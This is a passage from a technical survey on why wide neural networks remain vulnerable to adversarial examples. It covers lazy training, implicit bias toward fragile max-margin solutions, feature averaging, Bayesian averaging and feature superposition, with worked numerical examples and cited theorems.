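While the weights stay this close to their starting values W₀, the output is nearly linear in the weight changes:

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + (W − W₀) · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, calculated at the start. The entries of φ(x) are fixed features of the input, and training amounts to linear regression on them. The dot products φ(x)·φ(x′) form the neural tangent kernel, from which the kernel regime takes its name. Theorists rely on this regime, also called lazy training, because they can prove that gradient descent in it fits the training data and predicts well on new data.

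In 2022, Wang, Ullah and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that such networks keep the adversarial vulnerability of their starting point. The result covers all ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose weight vectors lie within C/√m of their random starting values. With high probability over the random start, a single gradient step of order 1/√d in length relative to the input flips the output of every such network at a given input. For any distribution of inputs on the sphere, attacks of about this size cause an error rate of at least 90%.

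The proof compares the trained network with the untrained one. Training changes the output at x by no more than a constant. It also switches at most about √m of the m units on or off, which is too few to cancel the network's steep initial gradient. Wang and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to adversarial training, since it covers every network in the region, however it was trained. Gao and colleagues proved in 2019 that adversarial training of very wide networks converges, assuming that a robust network exists near the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be incorrect.

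Their theorem needs a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If the constant is 1, no width meets both conditions until d reaches about 3 million. This requirement probably reflects the method of proof more than how networks behave, because the predicted pattern appeared in much smaller networks. Wang and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 to 100,000 units to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in images resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. They stopped training if any weight vector moved too far. All the networks had a test error below 1%, and the smallest step that flipped their answers shrank like 1/√d.

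Wang and colleagues then trained networks adversarially while keeping each weight vector within a set distance of its starting point. With 1,000 units and a maximum distance of 0.32, robust accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation radius slightly exceeded 5/√d, or 0.18 for full-size images scaled to length 1. They then fixed the radius at 0.2 and varied how far the weights could move. Once this limit slightly exceeded about 25/√m, or 0.8 for 1,000 units, adversarial training produced networks that the attack never fooled. These networks were no larger than the fragile ones, so the difference came from letting the weights move further, at least on this very easy task.

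Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang extended the kernel theory to adversarial training in 2023. They proved that a sufficiently wide network still behaves like a linear model on fixed features when it trains on attacked inputs, and for squared error they solved the equations of training exactly. In this solution, long adversarial training ends at the same function as ordinary training, because the attacks affect only how the network gets there. The robustness that the network gained along the way therefore fades. Fu and Wang suggest that this explains robust overfitting, the late decline in robust test accuracy that Rice, Wong and Kolter had observed.

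### Two models with opposite answers

The law of robustness makes about nd parameters necessary for a smooth fit to noisy labels. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, asked when that many parameters are also sufficient. They measured the sensitivity of a model f at a new input z,

S(z) = ‖z‖₂ × ‖∇f(z)‖₂,

where ∇f(z) is the gradient with respect to the input. If an attacker changes z by a fraction δ of its length, the output changes by up to about δ × S(z). A robust model needs a sensitivity that does not grow with the number of inputs or examples. The untrained ReLU network has a sensitivity of about 0.7√d, or 39 for CIFAR-10's dimensions. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, S describes typical inputs, and it stays the same if one rescales all the data.

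Their first model is random-features regression, which Hassani and Javanmard had studied under adversarial training. It has m hidden units and trains only its m output weights. Gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest weights. Bombari and colleagues proved that with high probability

S(z) is at least of order n^(1/6),

however far m exceeds nd. For 50,000 examples n^(1/6) is about 6, whereas √(nd/m), the lower bound from the law of robustness, has fallen to 0.12 at ten billion parameters.

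To fit the noise in the labels, the model also has to become sensitive to small changes in new inputs, and two quantities determine how sensitive. The first is the size of the interaction matrix, which describes how a new input's features change in the directions of the training examples' features as the input moves. The second is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel, the table of dot products between the training examples' features. Both grow in proportion to the width m, so m cancels when the first is divided by the second. Multiplying this ratio by the length of the input gives a lower bound of order d/√n on the sensitivity. Bombari and colleagues assume that n is well below d^(3/2), which makes d/√n at least n^(1/6).

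The theorem also requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, average to zero and have length √d, and the labels to contain independent noise. The width must exceed both n and d by logarithmic factors, but log m must grow more slowly than d^(1/8), so the theorem does not strictly cover infinite width. Finally, n(log n)^3 must be smaller than d^(3/2). CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition, because n(log n)^3 is 63 million and d^(3/2) is about 170,000, although n alone is only 50,000. Bombari and colleagues do not know whether they can relax the condition.

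The activation function must be smooth, and its average slope over Gaussian inputs must not be zero. Tanh, the sigmoid and smoothed versions of ReLU meet both conditions. A nonzero average slope means that each random feature contains a term that is linear in the input, similar to the linear classifier, which is vulnerable. The function x² has an average slope of zero because its negative slopes for x < 0 cancel its positive slopes for x > 0. For such functions, the interaction matrix is much smaller and the lower bound no longer applies.

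The second model is regression on the tangent features φ(x) of a network with one hidden layer. Bombari and colleagues build the hidden layer from two halves of m units each. The halves start with identical weights but enter the output with opposite signs, so the network computes exactly zero before training. Only the hidden layer's weights train, which gives p = 2md parameters. If the activation function is even, meaning that it takes the same value at t and −t, and n is at most of order m, then

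S(z) is at most of order log(m) × √(nd/p).

This matches the law's lower bound up to the logarithm. For this model, somewhat more than nd parameters are enough for low sensitivity. For this measure, the result also confirms a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj that some network with one hidden layer reaches the bound.

The two theorems show that the number of parameters alone cannot establish robustness, which also depends on which layers train and which activation function they use. Both models can have far more than nd parameters, and gradient descent takes each to the exact fit closest to its starting point. Yet the random features model with tanh units stays sensitive at every width that its theorem covers, while the tangent-kernel model with even units becomes insensitive soon after p passes nd.

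Bombari and colleagues tested both models with tanh and x² activations, on Gaussian data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. With x², sensitivity to changes in the Gaussian inputs kept falling as they added parameters. With tanh it levelled off, and in the tangent-kernel model the plateau was about ten times the values for x². The gap also appeared on both image data sets. They conjecture that the symmetry of even functions may be essential to the good result. If so, the result gives little reason to expect ordinary networks to be robust, since neither ReLU nor tanh is even.

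The positive theorem holds only under narrow conditions. It requires m to be at most of order d, and low sensitivity requires m to exceed n, so the data set must have fewer examples than each example has inputs. CIFAR-10 fails this condition because it has 16 times as many examples as inputs per example. Low sensitivity also has a drawback on isoperimetric data. Every smooth function is nearly constant on such data, so a model with low sensitivity fits labels of +1 and −1 at the training points but gives nearly the same answer everywhere else.

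The contrast with Wang and colleagues' theorem, in which every lazily trained network is fragile, comes largely from the function the network computes before training. In their proof this function is random and steep, and small weight changes cannot remove it. In Bombari and colleagues' model, the two halves of the network cancel it at the start, and they cite earlier work showing that robustness after lazy training requires such a start. The different activation functions may also matter.

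### Depth and initialisation

Extreme depth can remove adversarial examples from a random network, but only by making it useless. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers, each of a suitable width, usually computes a nearly constant function, where d is the input dimension. Every random layer draws the inputs closer together. The cosine between two perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to 0.32 after one wide layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. With d³ layers, or 29 billion for CIFAR-10, the network gives every image the same label.

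Montanari and Wu note that this example avoids adversarial examples only because the network assigns every input to one class. If a random network assigns a substantial share of the sphere to each class, concentration of measure ensures that adversarial examples exist at any depth. They may be harder to find with a single gradient step in deeper networks, because the function becomes rougher as layers are added.

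Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, examined more ordinary depths. They calculated how much the output of a ReLU network in the kernel regime changes, on average, when an input moves to a random point within distance ε. For inputs of length 1 and a network with one output, L layers and m units per hidden layer, their upper bound on this average is of order

ε × [ √(L³m/d) × exp(−m/L³) + √(1/d) ].

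The first term rises with width until m = L³/2, which is 500 units for ten layers, and then falls towards zero. Increasing the width therefore appears to hurt at first, then help, and finally make no difference. The bound also worsens with depth because of the factor L³.

This formula applies to He initialisation, which gives each hidden-layer weight a starting variance of 2/m. The older LeCun initialisation uses a variance of 1/m. The bound then shrinks by a factor of √2 with each extra layer, so depth seems to help. In experiments on MNIST, with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer, the average change rose and then fell with width, as in the formula. It increased with depth under He initialisation and decreased under LeCun initialisation.

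An upper bound that grows with width can't show that robustness gets worse, because the true value may lie far below it. In 2021, the groups of Boxi Wu and Hanxun Huang each published bounds that grow like √m, where m is the width. Zhu and colleagues later proved a bound on the same quantity that levels off, so the growth in the earlier bounds came from looser proofs.

Bombari and colleagues object that this quantity measures average robustness, because it averages over random perturbations instead of using the worst one. At the start of training, in a very wide network with He initialisation and 3,072 inputs, a random change within distance 0.01 of an input of length 1 alters the output by about 0.8% of its typical size, while a change of length 0.01 along the gradient alters it by about 55%. The plateau that Zhu and colleagues found at large widths is therefore compatible with severe vulnerability.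 Trends in the average are more informative than its level, because for a network with one output the average is proportional to the length of the gradient. If width or depth lowers the average, it also lowers the damage that small worst-case changes do to the output.

Even so, the benefit of depth under LeCun initialisation mostly reflects the smaller scale of the weights. LeCun weights are He weights divided by √2. In a ReLU network without offsets, this divides the output and the gradient by the same factor, so before training the two networks make identical decisions and have identical adversarial examples. Zhu and colleagues observe that the signal loses half its energy at every layer, which makes deep networks with LeCun initialisation hard to train.

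They also studied networks outside the kernel regime, with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. In this setting, their bound falls steadily with width, and in their experiments the average change was much smaller than under lazy training. But the theorem covers only the early part of training, and a network whose average slope is close to zero has not yet learned to separate the classes.

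### Averaging over infinitely many networks

A Bayesian neural network replaces a single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights. It starts with a prior, typically independent Gaussian weights, and Bayes' theorem turns this into a posterior that gives more probability to weights consistent with the training data. The prediction is the average output over the posterior. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* that, under certain conditions, this averaging leaves a gradient-based attack with no gradient to follow.

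Bortolussi and colleagues assume that the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. If a network has zero loss everywhere on that surface, an attack that follows the gradient has to leave it, as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's account. The data do not determine how steep the function is in directions away from the surface. Bortolussi and colleagues showed that, for any slope away from the surface at a given point, there are two infinitely wide networks that agree with the true function on the surface, one with that slope and the other with the opposite slope. The two slopes cancel in an average that gives both networks equal weight.

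The cancellation can be checked directly at infinite width. The average prediction at x is a weighted sum of kernel values K(x, xᵢ) over the training inputs, as in ordinary kernel regression. For a fully connected network, K depends on x only through the length of x and its dot product with xᵢ. Suppose all the data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, and x moves away from the subspace at a right angle. The dot products stay the same, and the length of x starts with a rate of change of zero. For example, an input of length 55 that moves by 1 becomes only 0.009 longer. The gradient of the average prediction is therefore exactly zero in every direction perpendicular to the subspace.

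The guarantee holds only for the average, and each network drawn from the posterior can still be vulnerable, however large it is. Averaging the networks removes the random slopes that come from their starting weights, much as the paired halves do in Bombari and colleagues' model. De Palma and colleagues also found that individual networks can stay vulnerable, in their case when the data's true labels come from a random network of the same kind. Averaged over the possible labels, a network drawn from the posterior is exactly as close to its boundaries as an untrained one.

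The other conditions are also hard to meet. Photographs do not lie in a flat subspace, although Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because nearby training examples influence a prediction most. Practical methods only approximate the posterior of a large network, because nobody can compute it exactly. The theorem also does not rule out sensitivity to changes within the subspace. The prediction is stable there only if the loss is small everywhere, which noisy labels can prevent. Regression on infinitely many random features uses the same formula, and Bombari and colleagues' theorem suggests that it is sensitive to changes within the space that the data fill.

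Bortolussi and colleagues found that the average gradient shrank as they drew more networks from the posterior, in experiments on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The Bayesian networks were also more robust than ordinary networks to attacks that don't use gradients. Across thousands of trained networks, the more accurate Bayesian networks tended to be more robust to gradient-based attacks, while the more accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust.

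## Which solution gradient descent chooses

Outside the kernel regime, the weights can move freely, and an overparameterised network may end up at any of many functions that fit the data, some robust and some fragile. Implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency to settle on some of these functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. If the bias favoured robust functions, it would fill the gap in the hopeful argument, which shows that a large network can represent a robust function but not that training will produce one. For some simple kinds of data, however, mathematicians have proved that the bias favours fragile functions.

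### Margins in weight space and in input space

The clearest results concern two-layer ReLU networks and logistic loss. An example with label y = ±1 and network output f(x) has a loss of log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which shrinks as y f(x) grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights after the network has classified every example correctly. Doubling all the weights and offsets of a two-layer ReLU network multiplies its output by four without changing its decisions. Once every example is classified correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit, and the final classifier depends only on the direction in which they grow.

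Around 2020, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, characterised this direction for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the training loss ever becomes small enough to guarantee that every example is correct, the direction of the weights converges to that of a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

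where θ is the list of all weights and offsets. This is a maximum-margin problem, because the smallest weights that achieve outputs of at least 1 are also, after rescaling, the weights of a given total size that achieve the largest outputs. A stationary point (or KKT point) satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one.

For a linear classifier w·x, a large margin in this sense is the same as robustness in l2. Every example is at least 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so the smallest weights put the boundary farthest away. In a network with a hidden layer, a large margin may not imply robustness.

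*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives a simple example with d training points, one on each coordinate axis at distance √d from the origin. Half are labelled +1 and half −1. One network that fits them has a unit for each point xⱼ, with weights 2xⱼ/d and an offset of −1. Each point switches on only its own unit, and an attacker has to move it by at least √d/2 to change the answer. A second network uses weights xⱼ/d and no offsets. It gives the same outputs on the training points with smaller weights, so it has the larger margin. But each point now lies at the threshold where all the other units switch on, and a change of length 2√2 can turn an output of +1 into −1. In 10,000 dimensions, that length is about 2.8, compared with the 50 needed to change the first network's answer.

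### Nearly perpendicular training points

Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow converges to fragile networks when the d-dimensional training points have length √d, are nearly perpendicular to one another and there are not too many of them. In 3,072 dimensions, the theorem covers up to 1,024 exactly perpendicular points. For random points, the limit is only of order √d/log d. If there are m points and both labels are common, an input change of order √(d/m) flips the network's prediction on every training example. A network with one unit per example could have resisted changes of order √d.

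The attack moves each point along a single direction, the sum of all the training inputs multiplied by their labels. For an example with label +1, the attacker subtracts a multiple of this sum. The proof first shows that the network outputs exactly +1 or −1 on every training example. Subtracting the sum raises the input to every unit with a negative output weight and doesn't raise the input to any unit with a positive one. After a short distance, all the units with negative output weights are active, and moving further lowers the output, which soon reaches −1. The direction depends only on the training data, so the same attack works on every two-layer network to which gradient flow could converge, whatever its width.

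Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with random labels in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. They trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, raising the learning rate along the way because the gradients become tiny. With as many examples as dimensions, they varied the width from 100 to 8,000 units, and the size of the input change needed to flip the networks' answers hardly varied. A robust network needs at most one unit per example here, so the widest networks had at least eight times as many units as robustness required. The attack also worked on training sets much larger than the theorem allows. With up to d^1.5 examples in d dimensions, at least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest, and one small change in a fixed direction flipped the answers on all of these.

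### Clustered data

Attacks on training examples should be easier to resist than attacks on new ones, but the theorem covers only a few perpendicular points, a much simpler case than ordinary classification. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended it to new examples and much larger training sets. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has a single label and a mean of length √d, the means are nearly perpendicular, and Gaussian noise spreads the examples around them. The noise vector can be as long as the mean.

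Frei and colleagues proved two results that hold, with high probability over the training set, for every stationary point of the margin problem. The network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, even if it has far more parameters than training examples. But if each label has a substantial share of the clusters, a change of order √(d/k) to the input changes the network's classification of nearly all new examples. The results require only about k(ln d)² training examples, or about 2,100 for 25 clusters in 10,000 dimensions.

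They also constructed a robust network that fits such data. It has one unit per cluster, and a negative offset keeps each unit off unless the input is near that unit's cluster mean. Only a perturbation longer than √d/8 can change the network's classification, however many clusters there are. Such a network exists at every width from k upwards.

The theorem doesn't depend on the width of the trained network. At a stationary point, each unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. Frei and colleagues add up the coefficients in these sums over all the units and show that the total is of the same order for every cluster. A wider network divides the totals among more units, but its output remains sensitive to changes along all k cluster means at once. This result, which applies to fully trained networks outside the kernel regime, is a direct counterexample to the claim that ordinary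 training of a large enough network produces a robust one.

### An illustration with 25 clusters

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. It has 25 cluster means in 10,000 dimensions, all at right angles to one another and each of length 100. Thirteen have the label +1 and 12 have the label −1. The attacker starts at μ₁, a mean with label +1.

One classifier adds up the signed means, u = y₁μ₁ + … + y₂₅μ₂₅, and takes the sign of u·x. The score at μ₁ is 100² = 10,000, since the other means are perpendicular to it. The length of u is 100 × √25 = 500, so the boundary is 10,000/500 = 20 away. To reach it, the attacker moves the input by 4 along each of the 25 directions. The component along μ₁ falls from 100 to 96, and the other 24 directions contribute 24 × 4 = 96 with the opposite sign, which brings the score to zero.

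Another classifier gives each input the label of the nearest mean. The means are perpendicular vectors of length 100, so any two are about 141 apart. An attacker starting at μ₁ therefore has to move the input half that distance, about 71, to make it equally close to a mean with label −1.

Both classifiers are accurate on clean data. If the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the noise vector has a length of about 100, but its component along u is typically only about 1, so the signed sum almost never makes a mistake. Clean test accuracy therefore does not show the difference in robustness between the two classifiers, which grows with the number of clusters, k. A perturbation of length 100/√k can flip the signed sum's prediction. That length is 71 for two clusters but only 10 for a hundred, while the nearest-mean classifier flips at 71 for any number of clusters.

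Frei and colleagues use the signed sum to explain their theorem, which shows that trained ReLU networks have a similar weakness. The theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified, so it does not predict a flip at exactly 20. Its conditions are also strict. With a noise level of 1, they require about 400 million dimensions for 25 clusters, and in 10,000 dimensions the noise level can be at most about 0.01.

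### Feature averaging

Training may lead to something like the signed sum because that solution has smaller weights. Doubling the incoming weights of a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged. The split that minimises ½‖θ‖² makes the incoming and outgoing weights equal in length, and the unit then adds the product of the two lengths to ½‖θ‖². The table uses this to compare three networks that all output ±1 at the 25 means.

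| Network | ½‖θ‖² | Shortest change that flips μ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, each pointing along the sum of one label's means | 0.07 | 20 |
| 25 units, one per mean, without offsets | 0.25 | 28 |
| 25 units, one per mean, with offsets of −1 | 25 | at least 50 |

The sum of 13 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only √13, or about 3.6, times as long as one of them, so a single unit that serves 13 clusters has a much smaller squared parameter norm than 13 separate units. The offsets add a lot to the squared norm here, partly because the inputs are so long. If the means had length 1, the robust network's squared norm would be only about eight times that of the two-unit network.

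Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that training from very small random weights leads to the two-unit solution, up to scale, however many units the network has. With such a start, the units' weights first change direction and only later grow. While they change direction, every training example that activates a unit pulls on it with equal strength, towards the example or away from it depending on the label. A unit that pushes the output towards +1 therefore tends to align with the average of the positive clusters.

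*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved the conjecture in a slightly different setting, with exactly perpendicular means and fixed outgoing weights. After a finite number of steps, every unit's weight vector is close to a multiple of the sum of its own label's cluster means. The network is almost perfectly accurate on clean data, but its robust accuracy is almost zero at a radius of order √(d/k). Unlike the theorem of Frei and colleagues, this theorem does not cover arbitrarily wide networks, because it fixes the width in proportion to k. It also requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which for ten clusters means ten billion dimensions if the constant is 1, but the same averaging appeared in an experiment with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions.

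More detailed labels prevent the averaging. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that if a network learns to predict each example's cluster, and the cluster probabilities are then summed within each of the two classes, the resulting classifier is robust to perturbations of order √d. Cluster labels alone don't guarantee this robustness. They also constructed a network that predicts every cluster correctly but is still fragile, because each of its units combines its own cluster mean with the sum of the cluster means in its class. Gradient descent doesn't reach this solution when trained with cluster labels, so its implicit bias favours robustness in this setting.

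They also tested the idea on ResNet18, a standard deep image network. One version learned to sort CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes. Another learned all ten classes, and its outputs were then combined into the same two groups. The version trained on ten labels was more robust, and the same was true on MNIST when the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Both versions had the same architecture, so the comparison is good evidence that labels affect robustness. But ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on all ten labels and are still fragile, so averaging across the labelled classes can't be the whole cause.

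### A different activation function

Min and Vidal proposed changing the activation function instead of the labels. Their polynomial ReLU raises a unit's usual ReLU output to a power p and divides it by ‖w‖^(p−1), where w is the unit's weight vector. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and w. In the 25-cluster example, a unit that points along the average of the 13 positive means has a cosine of 0.28 with each of them, so p = 3 reduces its output for each mean to a thirteenth, while a unit that points straight at one mean keeps its full output for that mean. Early in training, the examples closest in angle to a unit therefore influence it most, and it turns towards a single cluster.

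Min and Vidal calculated that, for means of length 1, the averaging classifier fails at an attack radius of about 1/√k, while the polynomial classifier resists attacks up to a radius of nearly √2/2. The illustration multiplies these radii by 100, giving distances of 20 and 71. In 2024, they had only experiments to support their claim that training finds the polynomial classifier.

Min and Vidal (2025) proved it a year later in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. With p above 2, small starting weights and tight clusters, gradient flow reaches a nearly optimal robust classifier without training on adversarial examples. They also show that no classifier can do much better. At an attack radius of √2/2, every classifier's error rate is at least the rarer label's share of the data, which is 48% in the 25-cluster example.

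This is the best case for robustness from ordinary training, and width contributes to it. For each mean, the proof requires at least one unit of the right sign to start closer in angle to that mean than to any other mean with the same label. If 13 units that push the output towards +1 start in random directions, on average between four and five of the 13 positive means will have no such unit. With 100 units, the expected number of means left out is below 0.005. Extra width helps to cover all the clusters, but only because the activation function makes the units specialise. With ordinary ReLU, the additional units would learn the same averages.

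The proof has some artificial conditions. It uses squared error, and it requires units to start well away from the borderline between two means. Random starting weights in high dimensions do not meet the second condition, but training from them still worked in the experiments. Min and Vidal note that the starting weights must be small, because large ones leave the network vulnerable when the data vary mainly in a few directions, as clustered data do.

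The evidence on real data is encouraging but limited. In the 2024 experiments, 500-unit networks that classified MNIST digits as odd or even became more robust to l-infinity attacks as p increased, with slightly better clean accuracy. However, their units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal saw a similar improvement when they trained two-layer networks on features that a pretrained image network had extracted from photographs.

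### Deeper networks, photographs and finite training

The result on stationary points covers ReLU networks of any depth, as long as rescaling all the weights only rescales the output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends it to deep networks without this property. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers two other optimisers, which may require a different norm for measuring the size of the weights. These extensions identify the margin problem that networks approach during training, but not whether its solutions are robust. The proofs of fragility still cover only two-layer networks. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes extending early alignment to deeper networks as widely open.

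Experiments suggest that adding a few layers does not remove the problem. In 2025, Min and Vidal trained several networks on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network and a network with tanh units were all fragile, but a two-layer network with p = 3 was nearly as robust as possible.

It is harder to say whether photographs resemble perpendicular clusters. If each CIFAR-10 class were one cluster, averaging would make a classifier's prediction change when the input was altered by about 1/√10, or 32%, of its length. A change of 8/255 in every pixel, a standard test radius, is only about 6% of the length of a mid-grey image. For averaging to produce errors at that distance, the data would need about 250 clusters. The classes may well contain that many distinct patterns, but nobody has shown that they do, and other mechanisms probably contribute.

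Features inside a trained network may fit the cluster model better than pixels do. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate clusters among such features to certify robustness. But clusters of features alone do not protect an image classifier, because a small change to the pixels can change the features a lot.

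The theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues also describe the limit of infinitely long training, but real networks stop much earlier. The finite-time proof of feature averaging partly answers this objection. But slow convergence can also delay a robust solution. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and +1. Gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, which is at 0, but the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

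The boundary's position is the difference between the two units' offsets divided by the difference between their weights. During training, the offset difference settles at a value that depends on the starting weights, while the weight difference grows like ln(t). If the weights start random and the offsets start at zero, as is common, the boundary is at 0 before training. Training moves it away and then brings it back very slowly. In more than 10% of the runs that fitted both points, the offset difference settled at 1 or more. The weight difference then has to reach at least 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the best position, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps with the step size of 0.05 used in these runs.

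Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitive and expect large networks to be no faster. That seems too pessimistic for their model. After a million steps the denominator is around 11, so if the numerator is 1, the boundary is about 0.09 from its best position. The network then resists perturbations up to about 91% of the largest possible size. The 25-cluster classifier that adds up signed means resists them only up to 28% of that size, and longer training would not help a network that converges to that solution.

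## Whether added width stops features from interfering

Feature averaging can make a network fragile even when it has enough units for every cluster. Too little width can also make a network fragile. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. Researchers often model each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which are the outputs of its units. A layer with m units has room for only m perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

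*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn overlapping directions for features when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. The activation is f₁ − f₂, and the network reads a positive value as feature 1 and a negative value as feature 2, so it makes an error only when both are present. If each feature is 1 in 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise, the expected squared error is 0.0002. Storing only one feature gives an error of 0.01, so training favours the overlap.

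### Three features in two dimensions

Place three vectors of length 1, w₁, w₂ and w₃, in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two is −1/2. If the features have values f₁, f₂ and f₃, the activation is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. To read feature 1, the network computes

w₁·h = f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2

and replaces a negative result with zero. The last two terms are interference from the other features.

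Suppose only feature 1 is present, with value 1. The three dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the network reads all three features correctly. An attacker then raises features 2 and 3 by 0.2 each. Each change lowers the reading of feature 1 by 0.1, so it falls to 0.8 even though feature 1 itself has not changed. The dot products for the two altered features are −0.4, so the network still reads them as absent. If the attacker raises both to 1, the three vectors cancel and h is zero, as it would be for an input with no features.

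With more features, much smaller changes to each are enough to distort the reading of another. For d vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, where d is greater than m, the squared overlaps between all ordered pairs sum to at least d(d − m)/m. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, this makes the typical overlap at least 0.095. If every overlap had that size, changing each of the other 999 features by 0.01 could shift the reading of one feature by 0.95. On ordinary inputs few features are present, and a negative offset in each unit removes the little interference they cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that an attacker can coordinate the contributions so that their sum exceeds the offset.

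The effect is milder if the attack is bounded in l2 norm. When the directions are spread as evenly as possible, a change of length ε shifts any one reading by up to ε√(d/m). This maximum is 1.22ε for the three vectors in the plane and 2.24ε for 100 features in 20 dimensions. When m = d it is ε, which is the effect of changing the feature itself.

### The argument for width

If the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are features, every feature can have a direction perpendicular to all the others. Changing one feature then does not change the readings of the others, and this source of adversarial examples disappears.

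The argument also suggests why ordinary training might find the robust solution. Interference causes errors on clean data whenever overlapping features occur together, so training should remove it once the layer is wide enough. More data would not have the same effect as more width. Elhage and colleagues note that even with unlimited sparse data, the best fit in a layer that is too narrow uses superposition and remains vulnerable to attack.

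Added width can remove adversarial vulnerability only if overlap between features is a major cause of it and wider layers use their extra dimensions to separate those features.

### Evidence from toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a list of feature values after squeezing it through a narrow layer. They made the features sparser from one network to the next, which increased superposition, and attacked each network with l2 changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient-based attacks worked badly because most ReLU units were off, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The l2 calculation suggests the same pattern, because the square of the shift is proportional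 to d/m.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 hidden units and 30 levels of sparsity. They added a little noise to each input so that a gradient attack would work. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension. The correlation was about 0.99 under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, but under the gradient attack, vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

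They also trained the same networks adversarially. At a given sparsity, these networks represented fewer features per dimension, and the features overlapped about half as much on average. In toy models, then, interference affects vulnerability, and adversarial training reduces interference. However, neither study varied the width. Making features sparser also changes the inputs, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should have made the sparse networks look less vulnerable.

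Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) varied the width in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their task, the input contains numbers between 0 and 1 that count as evidence for each of several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions and then computes a score for each class. The classes are the features in this setup. The table shows robust accuracy at a perturbation radius of 0.2.

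| Dimensions (m) | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

These results are the most direct support for the argument. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer and left the correct answer unchanged. Robust accuracy with equal numbers of dimensions and classes was still below 100%, probably because it includes errors that are not successful attacks, such as mistakes on clean inputs.

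Stevinson and colleagues also calculated which attack should work best. To move an input from class j to class k, the best l2 change is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j), where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions of the two classes. Attacks found by projected gradient descent were close to this prediction, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

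The mechanism also explains transfer, the tendency of an attack on one network to fool another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations among the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

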